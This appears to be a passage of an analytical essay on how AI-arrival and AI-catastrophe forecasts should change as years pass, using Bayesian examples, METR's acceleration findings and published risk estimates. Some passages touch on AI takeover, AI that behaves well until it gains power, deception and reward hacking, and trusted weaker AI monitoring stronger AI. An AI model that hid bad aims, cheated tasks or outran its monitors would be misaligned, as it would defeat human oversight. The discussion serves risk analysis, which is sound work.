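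The passing of time explains almost none of this revision. Even if he had put 2% on the first eight months of 2025, ruling them out would have lowered the 25% only to 23.5%. The rest of the revision came from estimating how much remained to be done. AI would first have to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. To reach that point by the start of 2028, the length of tasks it can complete would have to double every 96 days. He expected doubling to take 170 days, and gave the faster pace a chance of perhaps 25%. After that, he thought automating research engineering would probably take substantially more than a year, and automating the rest of AI research another three to eighteen months.

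The revision changed the middle of his distribution less than the early part. Before it, he put 25% of the probability before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032 and 50% later. Afterwards the figures were 15%, 30% and 55%. Five of the ten percentage points he took from the early years went to 2029–2032, so the chance of automation by the start of 2033 fell by only five points. If automation had not come by 2029, its chance of coming in 2029–2032 was 33% (25/75) before the revision and 35% (30/85) after it.

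The evidence counted against a sudden leap, which most scenarios of early arrival depended on. It also favoured steady, fast progress, because a levelling off soon after GPT-4 now looked less likely. Greenblatt saw a reasonable case that this should have raised the chance of arrival by 2033, but he judged that the absence of a leap outweighed it. One reader asked whether he was reading too much into one release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run. If so, a modest model was fairly likely even if AI could have advanced faster, which made the release weaker evidence than it seemed.

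He also made the higher estimate that Redwood Research published in spring 2026, which gave full automation perhaps a 26% chance by the end of 2028. Two rounds of models from Anthropic and OpenAI had exceeded his expectations. He had also seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years, provided that the results were easy and cheap to check. He had expected AI to manage tasks of this kind that were about four times as long as the other tasks it could manage, but the true factor seemed to be about twenty. But AI still had poor judgement in many domains, and its judgement was improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks.

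His figures imply that the evidence from early 2025 favored automation not arriving by 2029 by a factor of about 1.9, and that the later evidence favored it arriving by then by a factor of about two. These nearly cancel, and by March 2026 his estimate was roughly back where it had started, with fourteen fewer months left before the deadline.

Greenblatt has also named evidence that would change his mind further. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model had raised productivity fourfold. On one reading, this would mean that the model helped the company as much as if its technical staff had worked four hours for every one they actually worked. If that were true, he would "radically shorten" his timelines.

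### The evidence of late 2026

Seven months later, METR staff had evidence on almost exactly this question, after spending eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. They found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the past year as before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much researchers' labour must speed up to double the pace of progress. Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as from better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because ideas also get harder to find as researchers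 use up the easy ones, she guesses that labour is now sped up about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

Both figures far exceed Greenblatt's fourfold test. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as METR's findings imply.

Outsiders cannot fully check this evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The measured speed-up also depends on which models are included. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it is 1.9-fold for Anthropic's models alone and 1.4-fold for every developer's models together.

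The relevance of METR's report also depends on the threshold being forecast. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied the automation of AI research, but people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from automated AI research to AI that beats experts at everything. Someone who expected AI to automate its own research and then get stuck for lack of data from other fields has no reason to change that view. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly finds strong evidence that full automation of AI research is near, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold it back.

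The most striking results were in mathematics. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof is strong evidence against the version of account B in which AI trained by current methods cannot produce anything really new. It is much weaker evidence against the version in which AI struggles with messy work, because a computer can check every step of a proof.

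The same data on messy work can support either side. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, double the 23% in March. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that benchmark scores overstate the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time by a factor of 33 inside OpenAI and 41 inside Google, and that the gap is growing. A forecaster who treats benchmark horizons as a measure of real research work will therefore give A too much credit.

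The measured effects on the economy are small. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, and calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". More activity also does not always mean more output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before such tools, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

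How much these figures should lower a forecast depends on how soon powerful AI would affect them. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives only a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of such work within three years of AGI. On this view, small effects on GDP in 2026 were nearly as likely under A as under C, so they hardly change the weights. They matter more for a threshold that requires economic change, such as Ord's milestone of AI making half of all people unemployable.

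### A sceptic's tests

In spring 2025 one sceptic predicted that on 1 January 2030 AGI would neither exist nor be imminent. The reasons included AI's near-zero scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that are easy for people, and the lack of any clear effect of AI on productivity. The sceptic would count a high score on the puzzles within a few years as an incremental step towards AGI, though even a perfect score would not amount to AGI. Much better signs would be AI replacing people in several kinds of job for which nobody can write step-by-step instructions, or raising the profits of the firms that use it, as opposed to those that sell it.

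The first of these reasons no longer holds. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series. This is progress by the sceptic's own standard, and it should lower their confidence somewhat. The economic tests have not yet clearly gone against the forecast, but they are slow. If AI takes years to spread through the economy, someone who waits for profits and job losses could still be confident in the forecast after AGI has arrived.

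### Forecasts built from required steps

Some forecasters multiply the probabilities of the steps that must happen before transformative AI, and have no rival accounts to reweight. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* lists ten steps and gives the probability of each if the earlier ones have succeeded. The product of these probabilities is 0.4%.

Time alone lowers the chance of an invention that hasn't happened yet and raises the chance of avoiding a war that derails progress, because fewer years are left for either to happen. The last column of the table assumes that each invention or derailment has a constant yearly chance over the twenty years from 2023, and that none has happened by the end of 2026.

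| Step, by 2043 | Estimate in 2023 | After four quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 52% |
| AGI that learns faster than people | 40% | 34% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 13% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 52% |
| Huge growth in chips and power | 46% | 39% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 75% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 92% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 75% |
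| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 92% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | 96% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Four years without transformative AI halve the forecast, from 0.4% to 0.2%, but resolving a single uncertain step can change it far more. If running costs were certain to fall far enough, the original forecast would rise to 2.5% and the forecast after four years would rise to 1.6%. If the algorithms and the fast learning were also certain, the forecast after four years would be about 9%.

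The 2026 evidence bears heavily on some of these steps, though it does not fully settle any of them. The paper's 16% for running costs starts from an estimate that the computation done by a human brain would cost about 100,000 times too much on 2023 hardware. But in a spring post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated that AI could already do many easily checked software jobs that take people a month or more, for about what the people would cost. For that kind of work, at least, the brain's computation was a poor guide to cost. A careful forecaster would therefore raise the 16% substantially, but would not treat the step as settled, because it concerns AI that can do nearly everything, which might need much more computation.

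The mathematical proofs and the speed-up at Anthropic also support the step about algorithms. They are less relevant to fast learning, because that step in the paper concerns skills that people acquire over years from real-world feedback. They provide almost no evidence about robots. A forecaster should not raise the 60% for robots merely because the algorithms now look more likely, since that figure already assumes the algorithms exist.

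Even if every technical step were achieved, the five probabilities of avoiding derailment would multiply to 38%, or 46% after four years without a derailment. Anyone who accepts those probabilities must therefore put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 50% until much closer to that date, however capable AI becomes.

The paper concedes that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". It responds that the steps leave room for many technical routes, and that the probabilities allow for how success at one step would change the next. AGI would speed up the building of chip factories, for example, but would also make war and regulation more likely. This is a fair answer if the probabilities do allow for such effects. But people find it hard to imagine a world in which several unlikely things have already happened, and an estimate made for today's world will usually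 be too low for that one. Treating the ten steps separately also tends to hide how a surplus at one can make up for a shortfall at another, as when better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed.

### Ways to miscount the evidence

Forecasters can count elapsed time twice. In August 2025, at one doubling every 170 days, Greenblatt's month-long tasks looked four years away. A forecaster who measured AI again a year later and found it exactly on that trend would put them three years away. This new forecast starts from what AI can do now, so it already accounts for transformative AI not having arrived. Lowering it again because the year was quiet would count that year twice. Forecasters can check for this error by deleting the dates that have passed. A model fitted in December 2026 puts no probability on earlier dates, so if deleting them changes the forecast, the year has been counted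 twice. The weights given to rival models still need updating if they were set before the quiet year.

Forecasters can just as easily count progress twice. In his spring revision, Greenblatt warned that his forecast already assumed AI would speed up its own development as it approached full automation, so an expected speed-up was no reason to shorten it again. After METR's findings, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complained that many people were only now reacting to what Anthropic and OpenAI had long been saying about their own pace. He told them, "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago." Those who had already done so should count only what METR added, mainly independent confirmation.

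When a forecast's threshold moves, its definition changes along with its probability. Greenblatt's spring post gives a 30% chance that by the end of 2028 a leading company would rather fire everyone working on AI research than go back to the AI of 2020. That threshold is slightly easier to meet than full automation, for which he gave 26%. A reader who compared the 30% with the earlier 15% would attribute four points of the increase to new evidence when they came from the easier definition. Greenblatt avoided this problem by giving both numbers.

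Choosing the tests after seeing the results is harder to detect, since each chosen test may be sound. The usual sign is that the list of tests changes every year while the conclusion stays the same. Suppose there are ten independent tests of fast progress, and AI has a 60% chance of passing each under A and 30% under B. Passing one test named in advance is twice as likely under A. But the chance of passing at least one of the ten is over 99% under A and 97% under B, so finding a success among them is almost no evidence for A over B. A sceptic who searches the ten for a failure gets similarly weak evidence for B.

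Cotra avoided this by publishing her forecasts for 2026 in January. Her median forecast was that by the end of the year, the longest software task AI could complete half the time would be 24 hours long, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that a new model had already reached about 12 hours by early March, and that she thought her forecast much too conservative. The measurement was very uncertain, however, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because AI could already complete nearly all the long tasks in the test.

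Such noise weakens the evidence even from a test chosen in advance. If the test in the example with A, B and C gave the wrong result one time in five, a pass would raise A's weight to 58% instead of 69%, and the chance of arrival in 2028 would be 12.5% instead of 14.6%. Anyone who names a test for 2027 should therefore also name a replacement in case AI's abilities exceed what the first test can measure.

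## From a forecast of arrival to a forecast of catastrophe

A forecast of catastrophe combines the arrival forecast with the risk given arrival, r(t), the chance that catastrophe follows if transformative AI arrives at time t. Different evidence bears on each, so if a forecaster publishes only the overall chance of catastrophe, readers can't easily tell whether a change in it comes from the arrival forecast or from r(t).

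### The formula

Let f(t) be the density of arrival dates, so that f(t)dt is the chance, judged at the start, that arrival falls in a short period dt around time t. (It equals h(t)S(t), the hazard rate times the survival probability.) Each possible date contributes its own chance multiplied by the risk that goes with it. Adding up these contributions from the present, s, to a horizon H, and rescaling because the dates before s have dropped out, gives

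chance of catastrophe by H, given no arrival by s = (1/S(s)) × ∫ₛᴴ f(t) r(t) dt

The risk may well depend on the arrival date, but if r is constant the formula reduces to r times the chance of arrival by H.

The formula leaves out catastrophes that don't depend on arrival, such as one caused by a pathogen that someone designed using AI below the threshold. If these other routes are independent of arrival, the forecaster can multiply the chances of avoiding each and subtract the result from 1. Suppose the chance of catastrophe through arrival is 6.3% over thirty years, and other routes add 0.1% a year, or 3.0% over the thirty years. The total is then 1 − 0.937 × 0.970, or 9.1%. A year without arrival gives the forecaster no reason to change the 0.1%, but a year without a catastrophe from the other routes is some reason to lower it.

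The formula also assumes that the catastrophe happens at the moment of arrival. Mowshowitz separates several dates that people treat as one: when AI takes over AI research, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, when AIs are visibly in charge, and when everyone is dead. If the forecast event comes five years after arrival, only arrivals at least five years before the horizon count. The forecaster also has to keep to one definition of catastrophe. People might survive an AI takeover, so the probability given to takeover should be higher than the probability given to extinction.

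In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviews the head of the Alignment Research Center, who recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano sees "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and at significantly more than 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. Dividing 10% by a third gives a 30% risk of takeover if superintelligence arrives, but the one-third assumes that developers do not slow down, while the 10% allows for the possibility that they do. The figure for racing ahead matches the one-third better, and it implies a risk above 30%. These estimates are rough because Christiano gave round numbers in conversation. If the year passes without superintelligence, he will have to revise his forecast of when it will arrive, but that alone will be no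 reason to change the 30%.

### Deadlines and windows

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the probability at more than 10% "within the next decade". Marcus (2026) quotes both posts in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Coxon's sentence has a fixed deadline, while Hubinger's covers a ten-year window that starts when he writes it. If Hubinger repeats his sentence in 2031, after Coxon's deadline has passed, it will cover the years to 2041.

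The example with accounts A (current methods suffice), B (AI needs new ideas) and C (transformative AI is far off) shows how much this matters. We keep the original starting weights and assume, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe given arrival is 10% under all three accounts, whatever the date.

| Chance of catastrophe | At the start of 2027 | At the end of 2031, with no arrival |
|---|---|---|
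| By the end of 2036 | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| By the end of 2056 | 6.3% | 4.0% |
| Within the next 10 years | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Within the next 30 years | 6.3% | 4.5% |
| At any time | 10% | 10% |

For the deadline at the end of 2056, the chance of arrival is 63% at the start of 2027 and 40% five years later. The chance of catastrophe is a tenth of that, so it falls 2.3 points, from 6.3% to 4.0%. With the moving thirty-year window, which now runs to the end of 2061, it falls 1.8 points. Those 1.8 points are lost because A has lost weight and its fast years are over. The other half a point lost under the fixed deadline comes from having 25 years left instead of 30.

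With no deadline, the forecast stays at 10%. At the start of 2027, arrivals in 2027–2031 contribute 3.8 points of that 10%, arrivals in 2032–2056 contribute 2.5, and later ones contribute 3.7. Five years without arrival remove the 3.8 points, and rescaling brings the remaining 6.2 back up to 10, so the same total risk now comes from later arrivals.

Three people with identical beliefs could therefore give different reports in 2032. One could say that the risk had fallen by more than a third, another that it had fallen by more than a quarter, and the third that it had not changed. A reader who saw only the reports might think the three people disagreed about AI.

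The constant 10% depends on transformative AI being certain to arrive eventually. In the example it is, because even C's yearly chance of 0.5% adds up over centuries. If C's yearly chance were zero instead, the forecast with no deadline would start at 8.0%. Five years without arrival would lower it to 6.8%, because C's weight would rise from 20% to 32%. The same thing happens in the desk example, where each empty drawer makes it more likely that the letter isn't in the desk.

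The right horizon depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to start a ten-year research project on AI safety needs forecasts for particular years. Someone asking whether the problem is worth solving at all may care more about the forecast with no deadline, which changes little as years pass without transformative AI. A moving window is better than a fixed deadline for tracking how dangerous the near future looks, because its length stays the same.

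### When worry should rise first

People who think a catastrophe unlikely should usually expect to become less worried over time, because evidence tends to favour the truth. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, argues in an essay written soon after GPT-4's release that AI may be an exception. He gives two cases that the researcher Katja Grace suggested to him.

In the first, you are in a boat on a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall about two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. A waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 80% of 10%, or 8%. If you pass the one-mile point without seeing a sign, you know the waterfall is there, and your chance of dying rises to 10%.

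You could have predicted this rise from 8% to 10% with 80% confidence and still thought you would probably live. There was also a 20% chance that the sign would appear and the risk would drop to zero, so the average of the two outcomes, 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0%, is still 8%. The same averaging limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become.

The rise is smaller when signs are less reliable. If the authorities post signs on only half of the rivers without waterfalls, a missing sign raises the chance of a waterfall from 80% to 89%, and the chance of dying to 8.9%.

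The case also requires that you can't tell a big waterfall from a small one until you reach it. Suppose instead that half of all big waterfalls can be heard a mile away, and that small ones are silent. If you see no sign and hear no roar, you know there is a waterfall, but the chance that it is big drops from 10% to 5.3%. That is lower than the 8% you started with, so you should be less worried. If only one big waterfall in ten can be heard from that distance, silence lowers the chance only to 9.1%, and you should still be more worried than when you started.

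Grace's second case is a long car trip. You plan to leave at 3 p.m., with a 10% chance that the trip will fall through. If the drive carries a 1% chance of an accident, a figure far too high for most trips, then in the morning your chance of an accident that day is 0.9%. It rises to 1% as 3 p.m. approaches and nothing cancels the trip. Once you are driving, it falls with every uneventful mile, to about 0.5% halfway there.

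Carlsmith's own forecast had the same structure. In a 2021 report he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would develop the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. This implied a risk given arrival of about 8%. On reflection, he did not expect to feel 92% sure of survival when facing machines that outstripped people in science, strategy and persuasion. He soon decided that the 5% was too low and more than doubled it. Even certainty that such AI would arrive by 2070 would have raised the 5% only to about 8%, so his estimate of the risk given arrival must have risen.

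### Signs, miles and roars in the evidence about AI

For AI, Carlsmith compares the missing sign to an "AI winter", a long slump in progress and funding, or to a discovery that the whole thing was "fake somehow". Either would make transformative AI less likely within any period people care about. A year of strong progress without such news corresponds to a stretch of river with no sign.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and finds that most were too slow. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI able to replace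 a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

A slump in AI could begin in any year, unlike the sign on the river, which has only one possible place. The lack of a slump so far therefore makes the arrival of transformative AI more likely but not certain. Forecasters who think growth in computing power will end around 2030 should give a lot of weight to what happens then.

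When a catastrophe forecast has a fixed deadline, a year without transformative AI is like an uneventful mile of a trip, since one year fewer remains. With a moving window, a new year is added to the end of the forecast period for each year that passes, so only what forecasters have learned in the meantime can change the forecast.

A single year can be both a missing sign and an uneventful mile, as in the example of a test for fast progress in 2027. With the risk given arrival still at 10%, the results are:

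| Standpoint | Chance of arrival by the end of 2056 | Chance of catastrophe by then |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 63% | 6.3% |
| End of 2027, no arrival, progress ignored | 59% | 5.9% |
| End of 2027, no arrival, test passed | 71% | 7.1% |
| End of 2027, no arrival, test failed | 50% | 5.0% |

Someone who becomes more worried after a year without a catastrophe may therefore be reasoning correctly. But the rise from 6.3% to 7.1% comes entirely from the change in the arrival forecast, and on these assumptions the catastrophe forecast cannot exceed 10%, however fast progress is.

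A year in which transformative AI exists and causes no catastrophe would put some of the risk behind us and would also be evidence that the risk was smaller than feared. It is harder to say what we can learn from a year in which people widely use today's AI without catastrophe. If that AI could not have taken over even if it had tried, the year did not test the danger from transformative AI.

The roar corresponds to evidence about the risk given arrival. Carlsmith's examples of evidence that would comfort a worried person include progress in understanding how AI systems work inside, ways for people to oversee AI whose behaviour they can't follow, and an absence of deception or reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating at the task). None of these depends much on how many years have passed. If signs of deception would make people more worried, the absence of such signs must make them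 less worried. Carlsmith recalls overhearing a worried person in 2018 who would accept observations as reasons for concern but only theoretical arguments as reasons for comfort, and he objects that evidence doesn't work that way.

People disagree about how much comfort to take from the good behaviour of current AIs. In Patel's debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil, an important disagreement was whether the fact that current AIs mostly "seem to be pretty nice" is relevant to how AIs far more numerous and powerful than people would treat them. Good behaviour now is evidence against bad aims if such aims would probably show early, but it is much weaker evidence if AI with bad aims would behave well until it had power. Carlsmith thinks that some dangers would stay hidden in this way, but that others should give warning and researchers should look hard for it. The state of methods for controlling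 AI is also evidence about the risk. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and Lifland and colleagues judge that companies are not on track to align AI that can do their research for them. Both judgements would be worrying even if transformative AI were decades away.

### "They predicted doom and nothing happened"

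In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said "The Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Fortune (2025). In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) reviews years of warnings about lost jobs, unimaginable risks and loss of control, and comments: "None of that has come to pass." The column came out a month after Hubinger's ten-year forecast.

If two people agree completely about when transformative AI will arrive, years without it can't show which of them has the better estimate of the risk of catastrophe given arrival. Suppose one puts that risk at 10% and the other at 50%. In the running example, both gave a 62% chance that transformative AI would not arrive by the end of 2031. If it doesn't, they have predicted equally well, so someone who began with even odds between them should still have even odds. Their disagreement would be tested if transformative AI arrived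 in 2030 and it became clear within a few years that no catastrophe would follow. The first person gave that outcome a 90% chance after arrival and the second gave it 50%, so the odds should then move to 64 to 36 in favour of the first.

Someone who accepts the running example, with its 10% risk, gave a 3.8% chance of catastrophe from arrivals in 2027–2031, and so a 96% chance of none. Someone who thinks AI poses no danger at all gave a 100% chance of none. Five years without catastrophe would move even odds between them only slightly, to 49 to 51 against the first person. If the first person had instead put the chance of catastrophe by the end of 2031 at 90%, even odds would have moved to 9 to 91. People who made forecasts like that should lose most of their credibility if the date passes without catastrophe.

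Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* makes the same point with the example of a patient trying an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 milligrams may not be safe, but the patient takes it and nothing happens. The doctor repeats the warning at 250 and 500 milligrams, and again nothing happens. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The doctor had warned only that one of the doses might kill, without predicting which.

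The essay restricts this defence to dangers that grow until they become almost certain, as the danger of a drug does when the dose keeps rising. The defence would not excuse someone who predicted at every election that the winners would end democracy, since nothing guarantees that this will eventually happen. The drug analogy fits the arrival of powerful AI better than it fits the catastrophe that might follow. If research continues, AI will presumably become very powerful at some point, as any drug becomes toxic at some dose. But no similar rule guarantees that powerful AI will be catastrophic, so a forecaster needs a separate argument for r.

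El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, puts the opposing inference in probabilistic terms. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could redesign itself to become ever more intelligent. El Louadi argues that sixty years without this happening call for "a Bayesian update toward skepticism of near-term existential catastrophe". The update is in the right direction for the near term, but it should be small by now, because a sixtieth such year adds very little evidence to the first 59. El Louadi had stronger evidence in the lack of any sign that AI was speeding up its own development, but that evidence is out of date. METR now guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. El Louadi also states that standard techniques have reduced measured rates of catastrophic failure by orders of magnitude. Such measurements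 would be the right kind of evidence about the risk of catastrophe if transformative AI arrives, but the article cites none.

Sacks made a similar argument in a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces. He wrote that in the feared story, one leading AI improved itself and left the rest behind. Instead, rival models performed about equally well, kept overtaking one another and specialised in different things. This was evidence against a sudden leap by one company, and it also lowers the risk of catastrophe if close rivals make it harder for an AI to take over. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk given arrival at 15% with one runaway AI and 5% with many rivals, and thinks the two equally likely. If Sacks's evidence lowers the chance of a runaway to 30%, the overall risk given arrival falls from 10% to 8%. That fall comes from how AI developed, so the same observations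 would have counted for as much whether they took six months or six years to collect.

Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, offers a friendlier and more careful version of the argument. If 2028 comes and the situation feels "basically like it does today", Valentine thinks that people focused on AI doom should pause and seriously reconsider. Valentine suspects that their talk of the threat resembles a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but is really a loop, because they would keep saying that timelines were a little longer than they had thought but AGI was just around the corner. The proposal has the merit of naming a date in advance, but Valentine admits to having no precise definition of "basically like it does today". AI research has sped up so much since June 2025 that 2028 seems unlikely to meet that condition, at least as far as AI itself is concerned.

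Quiet years can legitimately affect the risk given arrival, as Valentine's suspicion suggests. People often hold their views about the date and the danger together, so if they get the date badly wrong, their judgement about the danger loses some credibility too. Suppose the risk given arrival is 15% under account A and 5% under B and C, which again makes 10% overall. After five years without arrival, A's weight has fallen from 50% to 27%, and the forecast with no deadline falls from 10% to 7.7%. This fall depends entirely on the link between early dates and high danger, since no one has learned anything new about how AI would behave. A forecaster who believes in such a link should therefore state it beforehand, and one who doesn't should leave r unchanged.

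Marcus's argument, by contrast, depends little on when transformative AI arrives. He rejects extinction by 2030 but grants that superintelligent machines will presumably exist eventually. His main objection is that nobody has explained convincingly how superintelligence with a motive to take over would lead to the death of every human. He is therefore claiming that the risk of extinction is low even if such machines arrive. Another ten years without transformative AI would not confirm that claim, nor would its arrival next year refute it.

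## Whether a later arrival is a less dangerous one

In the running example so far, transformative AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe whenever it arrives. Few people who worry about AI believe the risk is constant. Many think the world would be less prepared for it in 2029 than in 2045, and some think the opposite. If the risk depends on when transformative AI arrives, years without arrival can change the catastrophe forecast a great deal, even when nobody learns anything new about how dangerous AI is.

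In the example, transformative AI has a 38% chance of arriving in 2027–2031 and a 25% chance of arriving in 2032–2056. If the risk of catastrophe is 15% for an arrival before 2032 and 5% for a later one, the chance of catastrophe by the end of 2056 is 0.383 × 15% + 0.248 × 5%, or 7.0%. If 2031 ends without arrival, the chance of arrival by the end of 2056 is 40%, and the forecast drops to 40% × 5%, or 2.0%. If the later arrival is instead the more dangerous one, with the two risks swapped, the forecast starts at 5.6% and rises to 6.0%, even though the chance of arrival by the end of 2056 has fallen from 63% to 40%.

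| Risk given arrival | By the end of 2056 | Within the next 30 years | At any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% before 2032, then 5% | 7.0% → 2.0% | 7.0% → 2.3% | 8.8% → 5.0% |
| 10% throughout | 6.3% → 4.0% | 6.3% → 4.5% | 10% → 10% |
| 5% before 2032, then 15% | 5.6% → 6.0% | 5.6% → 6.8% | 11.2% → 15% |

Each cell gives the chance of catastrophe at the start of 2027 and then at the end of 2031, assuming transformative AI has not arrived by then. The three forecasters agree about when AI will arrive and see the same five years pass, but one becomes much less worried and another slightly more worried.

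Years without transformative AI raise the catastrophe forecast only if late arrivals are more dangerous than early ones, and how much more dangerous they must be depends on the forecast's horizon. With the 2056 deadline, they must be about 2.5 times as dangerous. With the moving thirty-year window, they must be 1.9 times as dangerous, and with no deadline any increase is enough.

### Forecasts that give the risk by date

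Hardly anyone publishes a risk for each arrival date. The forecasting site Metaculus has asked for one since October 2022, in *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on…* (2022). The page shows a risk of 50% if AGI arrives in 2025–2029, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040–2059 and 15% for the rest of the century. It lists these figures under "My Prediction" and gives no count of forecasters, so they may not be a crowd median. If we use them in the running example, the chance of catastrophe by the end of 2056 falls from 22% to 8% over five years without arrival. With a constant risk and the same starting point, it would fall only to 14%.

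An informal online poll used nearly the same periods. About forty people answered, most of them already worried about AI. Their median estimate of the risk was a little over 70% for arrival in 2025–2029 and about a third for arrival after 2060. Answers for the earlier period ranged from 3% to 99%, so respondents disagreed far more about the size of the risk than about whether later arrival would lower it. One respondent who expected the risk to rise put it at 28% for arrival before 2025 and 63% for arrival after 2060. Even that increase, a factor of 2.25, is slightly too small to make the forecast with the 2056 deadline rise in the running example.

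One poll respondent who explained their answers put the risk at 65% if AGI arrived before 2025, and five points lower for each later period, down to 45% after 2060. They thought extra time would matter little if making AI safe turned out to be easy, and would help if it took hard technical work. They were unsure time would help if success depended on governments and companies slowing AI down, because the leaders of a later race might not care about safety. Because they gave AGI only a 9% chance of arriving before 2030, and their risk estimates fell only slowly for later dates, ruling out arrival before 2030 lowers their overall risk only from about 50.5% to 49.5%.

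Some of these numbers depend more on definitions than on dates. Another Metaculus question, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), has stood at 2%. It covers only extinction within five years of AGI, whereas an existential catastrophe can also be a permanent loss of humanity's prospects that leaves people alive.

### What extra years would change

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, makes the fullest case that the risk falls with time. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, and argues that AI takeover is less likely in the later ones because more people and money will have gone into preventing it. Researchers will also have had eight to eighteen more years to work on the problem, perhaps with help from AI like today's.

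The note estimates that the effective altruism movement, which supplies much of the work on AI risk, has grown 10–25% a year. At that pace, its resources would grow two- to sixfold between the end of 2027 and the end of 2035. But capital spending at the largest technology companies has been growing about 70% a year. Unless that slows a great deal, safety work will shrink relative to that spending even as it grows. The extra years help most with problems that need solving only once, such as finding a reliable way to check an AI's aims, and less with work that has to keep pace with the number of AI systems in use.

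Forethought also expects AI to improve more slowly after a late arrival. AI could speed up its own progress by writing better software, designing better chips or building more chip factories. Software is the fastest of these to improve, and AI will probably automate it first, so an early arrival is more likely to bring a sudden jump. The most practical safeguards use weaker, trusted AI to monitor, test and help train stronger AI, and after a sudden jump the trusted AI would be too far behind to do this.

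The argument that a later arrival is less dangerous depends partly on how people use the extra time and partly on why AI arrives late. If each improvement in AI takes a lot of effort, AI will both arrive later and improve more slowly afterwards. A late arrival would therefore be some evidence of slower improvement, which gives a forecaster a reason to expect a lower risk in 2040. It doesn't give a government a reason to hold AI back, because a deliberate delay wouldn't make AI harder to improve.

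Toby Ord thinks that gradual progress would also make the danger easier to see. People now have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI might be dangerous, but closer to the threshold they will only need to look at what existing systems can do. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he argues that the American and Chinese governments could then agree, out of self-preservation, not to build superintelligence. Mass unemployment might also make slowing AI popular with voters.

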